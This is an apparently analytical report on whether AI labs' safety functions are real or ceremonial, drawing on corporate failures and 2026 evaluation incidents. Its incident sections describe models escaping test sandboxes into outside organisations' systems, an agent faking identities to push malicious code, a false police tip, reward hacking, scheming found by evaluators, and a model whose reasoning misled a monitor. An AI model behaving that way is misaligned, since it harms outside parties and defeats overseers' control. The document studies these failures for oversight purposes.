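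Other companies have made similar changes. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023 and pointed out that it still had a separate Office of Responsible AI. That November, Meta split up its Responsible AI team, moved most of the members to its generative AI group, and said they would keep supporting responsible AI across the company. These explanations may well be true, but a company winding the work down would probably give the same ones. It would help to know how many former team members still worked mainly on safety a year later, and whether anyone inherited their team's right to review products.

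Safety work can also grow without any new team. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort to improve security that began in April 2026. Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic gave up products it would otherwise have built, which is fairly good evidence that a worry about safety changed a decision. But the effort largely overlooked the source of that summer's trouble, the tests that Anthropic and its partners ran on new models, and counting the engineers would not have revealed this gap.

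### How ethics workers got changes made

Moving safety staff to other teams can do damage even if nobody loses a job. In a 2023 study, Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. One had three different bosses during a three-month internship and could not find out what his predecessors had already tried. Others depended on personal relationships with product teams, and each reorganisation broke up those relationships.

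They needed these relationships because they had little authority. Their colleagues were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help, until a suggestion threatened to delay a launch. One former ethics worker said that no vice-president was willing to defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a product. Teams often consulted ethics workers only after training a model, when there was little time to change it. Those who joined a project at the design stage had better experiences.

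The workers who succeeded did so by persuasion. One, whom the study calls Dave, would find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure that person attended when he presented his results. Another, Kate, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product, so in the company's files her successes would look like ordinary product improvements.

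The person with a concern usually had to prove that it was justified, the reverse of SUBSAFE's rule. The intern's job was to show that his company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw evidence concrete enough to prove it.

Ethics workers also struggled to say what would be good enough. When one of them recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether they needed to score 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. Frontier safety frameworks may have partly solved this problem by giving engineers a definite threshold to meet, though engineers can also aim to stay just below it.

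The interviews predate the first frontier safety frameworks, and most concern fairness and similar issues at large technology companies, not dangerous capabilities at AI labs. Many of the more than 150 people Ali and colleagues contacted declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the sample is also unusual. The people who agreed may have had more complaints than average, but those with the worst experiences may have felt least able to talk.

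A manager's confidence is weak evidence that a company has no fairness problems. In one interview, a director who did not work on ethics said that he had never needed his company's fairness team, and that such problems "rarely surface" because the company was well managed. But academics had criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

### Shares, exit terms and channels for concerns

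AI labs commonly pay their staff partly in shares, including the people who judge whether a model is safe. If a reviewer holds $2 million of shares and delaying a release would cut the share price by 2%, the reviewer would lose $40,000 by objecting successfully. The reviewer could lose far more in a disaster, which is a reason to be careful, but the loss on the shares can't exceed $2 million however many people the model harms. Shares therefore encourage some caution, though probably too little about the rarest and worst outcomes.

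A boss who dislikes an objection is a more direct threat to independence, as Enron's treasurer found when he had to negotiate against his own boss. At the two labs that have published the most about their safety reporting lines, the top of the line is not very independent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also leads its science, and OpenAI's safety advisers make recommendations to the chief executive.

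The agreements that staff sign when they leave a lab affect what outsiders hear. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to agree never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox reported this, Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company dropped the terms and released former staff from them. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had barred criticism, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

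A threat can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out, so the silence of people who left OpenAI before mid-2024 is weak evidence that they had no complaints. It would also be unwise to compare the number of public critics before and after that date.

Both companies have since described formal channels for raising concerns. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024. Anthropic's framework of the same month let staff report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, with reports about the officer going to the board. A channel's existence matters less than whether staff trust it. Dave left his company because he expected to become the whistleblower if something went wrong near a launch, and saw no protection for himself. A board could ask how many reports the channel has received, what changed as a result, and whether the people who made them still work there.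 Whistleblower laws matter mainly when the internal channel has failed.

### How long bad news took in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then began checking its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests.

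A week later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem in its own tests, mostly with the same company's Claude Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet. The table also includes a smaller incident in which Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

| Incident | When it happened | When the tester found it | When the tester published it |
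|---|---|---|---|
| Three intrusions during Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| A fourth intrusion during Anthropic's tests | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | By 7 October, when Anthropic told the police | 9 October |
| Attacks during AISI's tests | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

Nearly all the delay in the first three intrusions came before anyone knew about them. The earliest went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. Anthropic began notifying the affected organisations within three days of finding the intrusions and published its account three days after that. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions either.

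This is a different failure from Boeing's, where delegates knew about the ten-second simulator result but the regulator apparently did not. At Anthropic, the evidence seems to have been in transcripts that nobody had read. If a director had asked in June whether managers were suppressing bad news, staff could honestly have said no. But if an employee had raised the danger earlier, Anthropic's account might not mention it, so some bad news may still have failed to reach the company's leaders.

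Anthropic admits that it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three intrusions involved six of the 141,006 test runs that it later searched. If a lab reviews a random share s of its transcripts, the chance that the sample includes at least one of six bad runs is

1 − (1 − s)⁶.

A 1% sample of transcripts would include at least one showing the intrusion about 6% of the time, and a 10% sample about 47% of the time. The lab would have to review 39% of its transcripts to have a 95% chance of including one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the problem. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find a rare intrusion, though it is a reasonable way to estimate how often something common happens.

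The full search also missed some transcripts of tests that had internet access, including that of the January intrusion. Anthropic discovered this in August while assembling transcripts for METR to examine. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had a model look more closely at the 9.2 million that seemed suspicious, but found nothing else as serious.

AISI was much quicker. Its *Incident Report* says security staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of noticing data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. By then an agent had created false identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, and the volunteer had refused. AISI's speed was partly luck, because it had no system for watching the tests as they ran and its general security monitoring happened to catch the traffic.

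AISI concedes it was too slow to reconsider its policy of open internet access as models improved. The agents began misbehaving four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic had stopped its own cybersecurity tests. It would be worth finding out whether Anthropic had warned the other organisations testing its models by then, because a lab can share bad news quickly among its own staff and still be late to tell its partners.

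The delay over the false tip is harder to assess. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, 81 days after it was submitted. The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. If someone at Anthropic noticed the tip in July, the company was slow to pass on the news, but if nobody noticed until October, the problem was again detection. The date of the first internal message about the tip would show which happened.

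Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) treats this kind of behaviour as much less severe than the intrusions. That seems fair, since the tip did no known harm, but the police could hardly judge for themselves until they heard about it.

### The first explanation was too kind

In July Anthropic described the three intrusions as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew much of this explanation. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model admitted more often that it might cause harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

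The July report also described the behaviour of the newest model involved as somewhat reassuring, because the model had stopped its attack once it identified its target as real. When the researchers reran that model, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic now thinks the model may have stopped the first time by luck.

A company under pressure to explain itself quickly will be tempted to choose the least damaging reading of thin evidence. But Anthropic corrected its account within six weeks, published one of the transcripts and said it should not have made such strong claims. Its alignment staff reached a harsher conclusion than the first report had, even though they were partly assessing the results of their own company's training. That is a good sign, though a weaker one than the same conclusion from someone with no stake in the results.

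### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. Before restarting them, it built a system that detects when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then blocks the action, ends the test and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still closed at the end of August. Outside testers now have to check that a test environment is sealed and that the task has a solution, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the environment.

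After the October disclosures, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). AISI has also stopped giving models open internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. These changes are easy to verify and hard to fake. However, a model that cannot reach the internet may look less capable than it is, and a lab might then release it with weaker safeguards.

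Bad news had sometimes changed Anthropic's decisions before the incidents. In February 2026 staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to win rewards without doing its assigned tasks, and the company threw away three days of training. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for defects and withdrew those until they were fixed.

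Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about training environments as false alarms. Reviewers can easily do this without bad intent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are defective, and an automated monitor flags 80 of those along with 90 sound ones. More than half of the 170 warnings are false, so a reviewer gets used to dismissing them. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses a fifth of the valid ones, 16 defective environments stay in use, in addition to the 20 the monitor missed. Checking a random sample of dismissed warnings would show how often this happens. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings.

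### Whether the tests cover the risks that labs name

Lehman's stress tests left out whole classes of assets, while the gap in Anthropic's testing was narrower. Its August 2026 risk report has a section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, and Anthropic had already described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models. Yet its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic explains that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

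Comparing a list of risks with a list of tests would not have exposed this, because misalignment would have appeared on both. An auditor would also have to ask what conditions the lab ran each test under and whether the model would meet them in practice.

Anthropic has since added such an exercise. In the simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The company is unsure how much this reveals about real behaviour, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

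AISI's figures need similar care. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did so in one of 35. But the nine runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, so the model wrongly believed it could not succeed within the rules.

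The monitors meant to catch what the tests miss can fail too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. They caught the other intrusions in the test but would have missed the one by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion, that everything was simulated. If a model misjudges its situation in 10% of cases and an independent monitor misses 10% of those, only 1% of cases get through. If the monitor repeats all of the model's misjudgements, the full 10% get through. Boeing's single sensor had a similar weakness, because nothing independent checked its reading. Anthropic's new live monitors, however, which can block an action before it happens, caught these behaviours reliably.

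An outside reader of the risk report could not easily have found such gaps. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight.

OpenAI has a more basic gap. It lacks a robust test for long-range autonomy, and by its own reading some of its safeguards depend on that autonomy. Anthropic's gaps are better documented mainly because it has published so much about them, so the number of faults each lab has admitted is a poor basis for ranking them.

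## Outside checks on AI labs' safety functions

Lehman, Enron and Boeing each had an outside checker that saw some of the problems but did not stop them. The SEC learned that Lehman was over its risk limit, Arthur Andersen's partners privately worried about Enron's partnerships, and the FAA certified the 737 MAX. Each checker depended on others for things such as fees or information. Whether AI labs' outside checkers are better placed depends on who pays them, who grants them access, whose expertise they rely on, and what happens when they object.

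### Private evaluators and government testers

Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test models for some of the labs. METR relies mainly on donations, though labs give it free use of their models. Some other evaluators charge the labs. The evaluators all have their own expertise, but the lab decides which version they test, for how long, and which internal documents they can read. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that labs can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of this work, under contracts whose terms are rarely public.

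An outside evaluator can't stop a release, but a lab may listen to it. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice, said it had largely fixed the underlying problem, and released a later version. The effect of Apollo's objection is hard to judge because Anthropic had already found the problem itself. A request for records can achieve more than an objection. Anthropic discovered the January 2026 intrusion while assembling transcripts for METR.

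Taxpayers fund Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but both depend on the labs' cooperation because they test unreleased models under voluntary agreements. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That is a good result, but the fix required little of OpenAI, so we can't infer from it what the company would do if a government institute asked it to hold back a model for three months.

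Federal policy in the United States still leaves much of this oversight to the companies. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported in October 2026 that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out, though the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly also stepping up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

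### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

Signatories to that chapter give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on the risks of each of their most capable models. They must also let independent evaluators test each of those models, unless it is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

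The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has its own staff and a panel of independent scientists, though it still starts from what the companies report.

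These are the strongest powers any of the checkers has. But a company can release a model without the Commission's approval, so the Commission would usually act only after release. With only four months of enforcement by December 2026, there is very little record to judge it by.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. An analysis for the California Legislature lists several late changes to the bill. One lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. Another requires labs to send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments of models they use internally, rather than publish the assessments.

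California's AI safety law, SB 53, faced its first serious test in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the incident below the threshold for mandatory reporting. Late amendments had raised that threshold by limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should not have vetoed his earlier, stronger bill.

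The attorney general investigated anyway and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can require a lab to hand over internal records that it would never publish, so this one may reveal more about OpenAI's safety function than an incident report would have.

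New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lets the attorney general seek penalties from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. By default, every three months they must also send a new state office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state could therefore learn of a danger before a model is released, which published documents seldom allow.

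But New York defines a critical safety incident narrowly too. An incident counts only if someone dies or is injured, if harm results from a catastrophic risk, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore go unreported in New York. The Department of Financial Services, which houses the new office, could perhaps clarify this, since it has broad authority to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

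New York's AI oversight office will need people who can understand what the labs send it. The FAA had 45 people overseeing Boeing and still knew too little about MCAS. In September, Spangler reported the New York office's first full-time hire (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

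Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026. It also requires large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their frameworks.

| Checker | Who pays | Who grants access | Whose expertise | What happens when it objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private evaluators | Donors or the lab | The lab | Their own | The lab decides |
| AISI and CAISI | Taxpayers | The lab, by agreement | Their own | The lab decides |
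| European Commission | Mostly taxpayers | The law | Its own, outside scientists' and the lab's | Fines, or limits on offering the model in the EU |
| California | Taxpayers | The law for reports, a subpoena for more | Mostly the lab's | A lawsuit for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Labs, through a compulsory charge | The law, for reports and summaries | Mostly the lab's, so far | A lawsuit for up to $1 million, then $3 million |
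| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | The lab | The law | The auditor's | A redacted public report, and possibly a lawsuit by the state |

The American fines are small. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour, while the European maximum fine for it would be $300 million. If releasing a model a week early raised that week's revenue by 5%, the company would gain almost $10 million, over three times New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation.

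A finding that a lab broke its own framework could still hurt the lab, for example by worrying investors or supporting a lawsuit. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that even voluntary standards carry some legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not just by what was common.

None of the three state laws lets an official block a release because the model is too dangerous. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text dropped the ban. New York does bar large developers from operating unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs, but this is closer to a registration rule than a safety check.

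The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this restraint, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), similarly describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own practices while the government verifies their claims. It adds that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it is told enough about serious incidents. The Hugging Face incident supports the second point.

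California may go further. In early December 2026, its attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers want independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies. Working on site would help the auditors, but the New York Fed had staff inside Lehman during its last months and did not make the bank change course.

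### Whistleblowers and the law

An outside checker may learn that a safety function is ceremonial only if an insider reports it. SB 53 forbids labs from retaliating against staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and staff can sue if labs retaliate. Labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their directors and officers every quarter. Enron's directors had no similar channel when the treasurer complained about Fastow.

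Winshell (2025) points out in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the protection is narrower than it sounds. Late amendments limited it to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and removed contractors. At Boeing, a rule like this would probably have covered the delegates who questioned MCAS but not Ed Pierson, the factory supervisor who warned about production pressure. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees if they report something they reasonably believe is illegal. That law helps more now that breaking a framework is illegal, but it doesn't clearly cover a danger that breaks no rule.

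Illinois copied California's protections. New York's law has none of its own, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

### What an auditor would need to see

Brundage and colleagues want audits to go well beyond testing a model. They define frontier AI auditing as a process in which a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies a lab's safety and security claims and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already assess AI labs, so they know the work well but might also gain from more of it.

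The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word, and examines the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading labs. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at level 3 or 4.

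Detecting ceremony probably doesn't require level 4. As Meyer and Rowan stressed, people can maintain a ceremonial structure in good faith, so there may be no deception to uncover. The auditor mainly needs governance records and interviews with staff. The access Brundage and colleagues propose includes both, along with records of how a lab allocates its computing power, which would have shown whether OpenAI's Superalignment team got the fifth it was promised.

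It matters a great deal who chooses the records. Suppose that safety staff objected 20 times in a year and managers overrode 12 of the objections. If the auditor picks five at random, the chance that managers had accepted all five is

C(8,5) / C(20,5) = 56 / 15,504 ≈ 0.4%.

If the lab picks the five, it can show only objections that managers accepted. Even a random sample misses objections that nobody wrote down, so the auditor should also choose whom to interview and include people who have left the lab.

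Illinois law comes close to requiring this. DLA Piper notes that the auditor must assess the lab's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. A serious auditor could read "empowerment" as a reason to ask what happened when those people objected. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) adds that if a developer has not substantially complied, the report must explain each deviation.

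But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observes that the audit checks a lab against its own standards. It can find policy-practice decoupling, where a lab doesn't follow its own framework, but may miss means-ends decoupling, because a lab that follows a weak framework would pass. The lab also redacts the report before it goes to the state, and the law gives no agency an explicit right to see the full version. New York made a similar choice. Its original bill would have let the attorney general read a developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final version sends reports to the new office instead.

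### An auditor who reports to the board

Jonas Schuett, a governance researcher, argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that labs should also employ their own auditors. In a model many large companies use, managers own the risks they take, the safety function advises and challenges them, and internal auditors check whether both are doing their jobs. The auditors report to the board instead of the chief executive. Schuett thinks they could find risk practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and be a contact for whistleblowers.

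Internal audit would help with a problem that outside audits handle badly. Internal auditors are there all year, can read confidential material without a special contract, and may hear about a dispute while there is still time to act. The EU's code similarly requires signatories to make somebody responsible for giving the board assurance about their risk management, with support from an internal audit function or an equivalent.

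The telecoms company WorldCom shows what such a function can do. In 2002 its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, found suspicious accounting entries. The finance chief asked her to postpone the audit, but she continued and took the matter to the chairman of the board's audit committee. Within weeks, the company had dismissed the finance chief and admitted to misstating about $3.8 billion. Her objection changed what the firm did, though too late to save WorldCom, which filed for bankruptcy that July.

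Schuett accepts that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. Internal audit also depends on the directors, who may not be able to do much about a report if the lab's founders can outvote everyone else.

### Objections to audits

Audits take money and, probably more important to a lab, time. If an audit takes three months and the lab releases a model every two months, the report will describe a model that the lab has already replaced. Brundage and colleagues reply that some things need checking more often than others. An auditor can examine governance and safety culture periodically, without holding up any launch, and again after a major release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring can track whatever changes daily. A finding should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold.

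Labs also have secrets worth protecting, including details that could help someone steal a model or build a weapon. Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and possible buyers, and Brundage and colleagues propose similar arrangements for labs, such as letting only some members of the audit team see certain documents, on the lab's premises. The board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report, and the public would get a shortened version. These arrangements would address most of the worry about leaks, but a journalist would have to trust the auditor instead of the lab.

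The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. The EU's code excuses companies that can't find an evaluator, which suggests that its drafters expected this to happen. Experts also change employers. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers had gone to Anthropic, another to the California agency that receives SB 53's incident reports, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but an auditor who hopes to join a lab has a reason not to annoy it. Brundage and colleagues suggest accreditation, partnerships between small audit firms, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and labs. The shortage may be less severe for judging whether a safety function is ceremonial, because an experienced investigator can compare objections with decisions without knowing how to train a model. But judging whether the tests measure the right danger takes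 rare expertise.

The most serious objection is that audits will become ceremonial too. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which found that critical safety problems had persisted beneath formal compliance and that the system encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A lab that chooses and pays its auditor could also shop for a lenient one. Suppose that each auditor has a 60% chance of failing the lab, independently of the others. A lab that quietly sounds out three of them has a

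1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

chance of finding at least one that would pass it, compared with 40% if it had to accept the first.

To address this risk, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that prevent such shopping and call for urgent exploration of other ways of paying auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to inspect the firms that audit public companies. In 2023, the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed. The inspectors deliberately look at riskier audits, so the figure overstates how common the problem is. Still, it shows that inspectors can find bad audits and that auditors were still producing them after twenty years of inspections.

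## How far the comparison with AI labs holds

Better audits are most urgent if AI labs are heading for failures like those at Lehman, Enron and Boeing. Barkett and colleagues make the fullest case that they are, basing it on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster.

Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process in which people come to accept departures from a safety norm because nothing terrible has followed. Decoupling can begin on the day a firm adopts a rule, since the rule may never govern the work, whereas in normalisation people gradually relax a rule that once did. A safety function that constrains its firm today could become ceremonial this way without losing any staff or formal powers.

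A safety function can fail without anyone being reckless. On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, argued against flying in freezing weather, and managers overruled them. The managers who approved the launch sincerely believed that it was safe. People had once needed to show that a launch was safe, but after years of flights that returned with damaged seals, and under a repeatedly delayed schedule, the engineers had to show that this one was unsafe.

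### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues trace four mechanisms through Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They think AI labs now have all four.

Production pressure, the incentive to treat safety work as an obstacle to the schedule, is the easiest parallel to document. Labs compete with each other, as do their governments, and some lab leaders say this competition has shaped their safety policies.

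False assurance from past success comes from treating a clean record as stronger evidence than it is. Suppose that the chance of a serious accident is 0.1% for a lab's first model and doubles with each new one. The lab has about a 94% chance of getting through six releases without an accident, so it should expect a clean record. But the seventh release carries a risk of 6.4%, slightly more than the first six combined. The example assumes that risk grows quickly, and a lab that cites its past releases as proof of safety is making the opposite assumption.

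People can make this mistake even without a commercial motive. Britain's AISI kept giving models open internet access in its tests as the models became more capable, and later admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider this access.

Structural secrecy means that the division of labour keeps information from the people who could act on it, without anyone hiding it. At Three Mile Island, operators had spent years handling small faults with informal workarounds that they did not report systematically. When a relief valve stuck open, their instruments gave contradictory readings and they misjudged the state of the reactor. For the labs, Barkett and colleagues rely largely on public statements by safety researchers who resigned. Those statements are good evidence that some staff felt unheard, but they seldom show what information failed to reach whom. The main problem in Anthropic's 2026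 intrusions seems to have been that nobody had read the transcripts.

The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight, as when the FAA handed Boeing more and more of the 737 MAX's certification. AI labs also write, run and enforce many of their own tests, and the expertise to check them is concentrated inside the labs. But outside oversight of the labs has grown since 2023, when there was hardly any. The European Commission can now fine labs, and California can sue those that break their own frameworks. It matters more whether the checkers are learning as fast as the models are improving, and Barkett and colleagues think the gap widens every year.

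They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review covered studies that had applied Vaughan's idea, so it is better evidence that normalisation can happen in these industries than that it usually does.

### Evidence that also fits learning

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun", because the full record of a drift towards disaster exists only after the disaster. They accept that resignations, revised policies and models that behave worse in use than in tests would also appear at organisations that were learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish drift from learning, they check whether policy revisions follow safety findings or rivals' moves, but this test is only partial and gave mixed results for Anthropic.

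Barkett and colleagues also concede that people in AI safety are much more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing staff were at a comparable stage. They acknowledge another difference: an engineer can inspect a worn seal, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or just how the model works. They think this difference makes the danger greater, because people can't correct problems they can't see.

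That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test. If visible warnings count as drift and their absence counts as hidden drift, it is hard to say what a healthy lab would look like. AI failures are also easier to investigate in one way, because labs have a tool that few accident investigators have had. Anthropic could rerun its model from the middle of a real intrusion to test why the model had acted as it did, whereas nobody could fly Challenger again with warmer seals.

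### Paperwork and reviewers without a veto

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis from safety engineering in *Unsafe at any AUC*, whose title refers to a common score for a model's performance. They argue that AI developers treat safety as a property of the model that a good score can establish, although accidents come from the whole system, including managers, deadlines and users. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators insisted that they had followed their procedures, and investigators found no single broken part that explained the explosion.

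One lesson that Kroll and colleagues think AI developers have not learned is about symbolic compliance, in which a firm adopts the appearance of safety without reducing the risk. Documents describing a model's data and design can help if people use them while they are still making decisions. If staff fill them in afterwards, they become what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "expensive but meaningless rituals". A large amount of irrelevant paperwork can be worse than none, because it hides the choices that mattered.

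Appointing an official critic can fail in the same way. In experiments on group decisions, a person told to play devil's advocate had limited effect when the others knew the dissent was a formality. Kroll and colleagues want critics to have independence, information, protection from retaliation and real influence. They add that letting somebody raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive.

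They offer less evidence about the leading labs. They list safety reviews without veto power as a typical fault of AI development, but don't show which companies have this fault, and most of their AI examples involve products such as hospital software or a self-driving car. They also reject the idea of catastrophic risk from hypothetical future AI, which they think distracts from the harm real systems do. Many people at the labs would therefore disagree with them about the danger, while accepting their account of organisations.

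### Candour and staff who joined for safety

Boeing seems never to have told the FAA about its ten-second simulator result. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of their models breaking into other organisations' systems, and Anthropic later withdrew a more charitable explanation it had given. This difference favours the labs, because outsiders can check a published account and hold the company to it.

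A lab's published incident reports are stronger evidence that it isn't concealing problems than that it hasn't normalised them. NASA's engineers had openly documented damage to the shuttle's seals for years, and documenting it became part of accepting it. Labs also choose what to publish, and Barkett and colleagues observe that talking about safety is part of some labs' commercial identity. A useful check would be whether the same kind of incident keeps appearing in a lab's reports with the same promised remedy.

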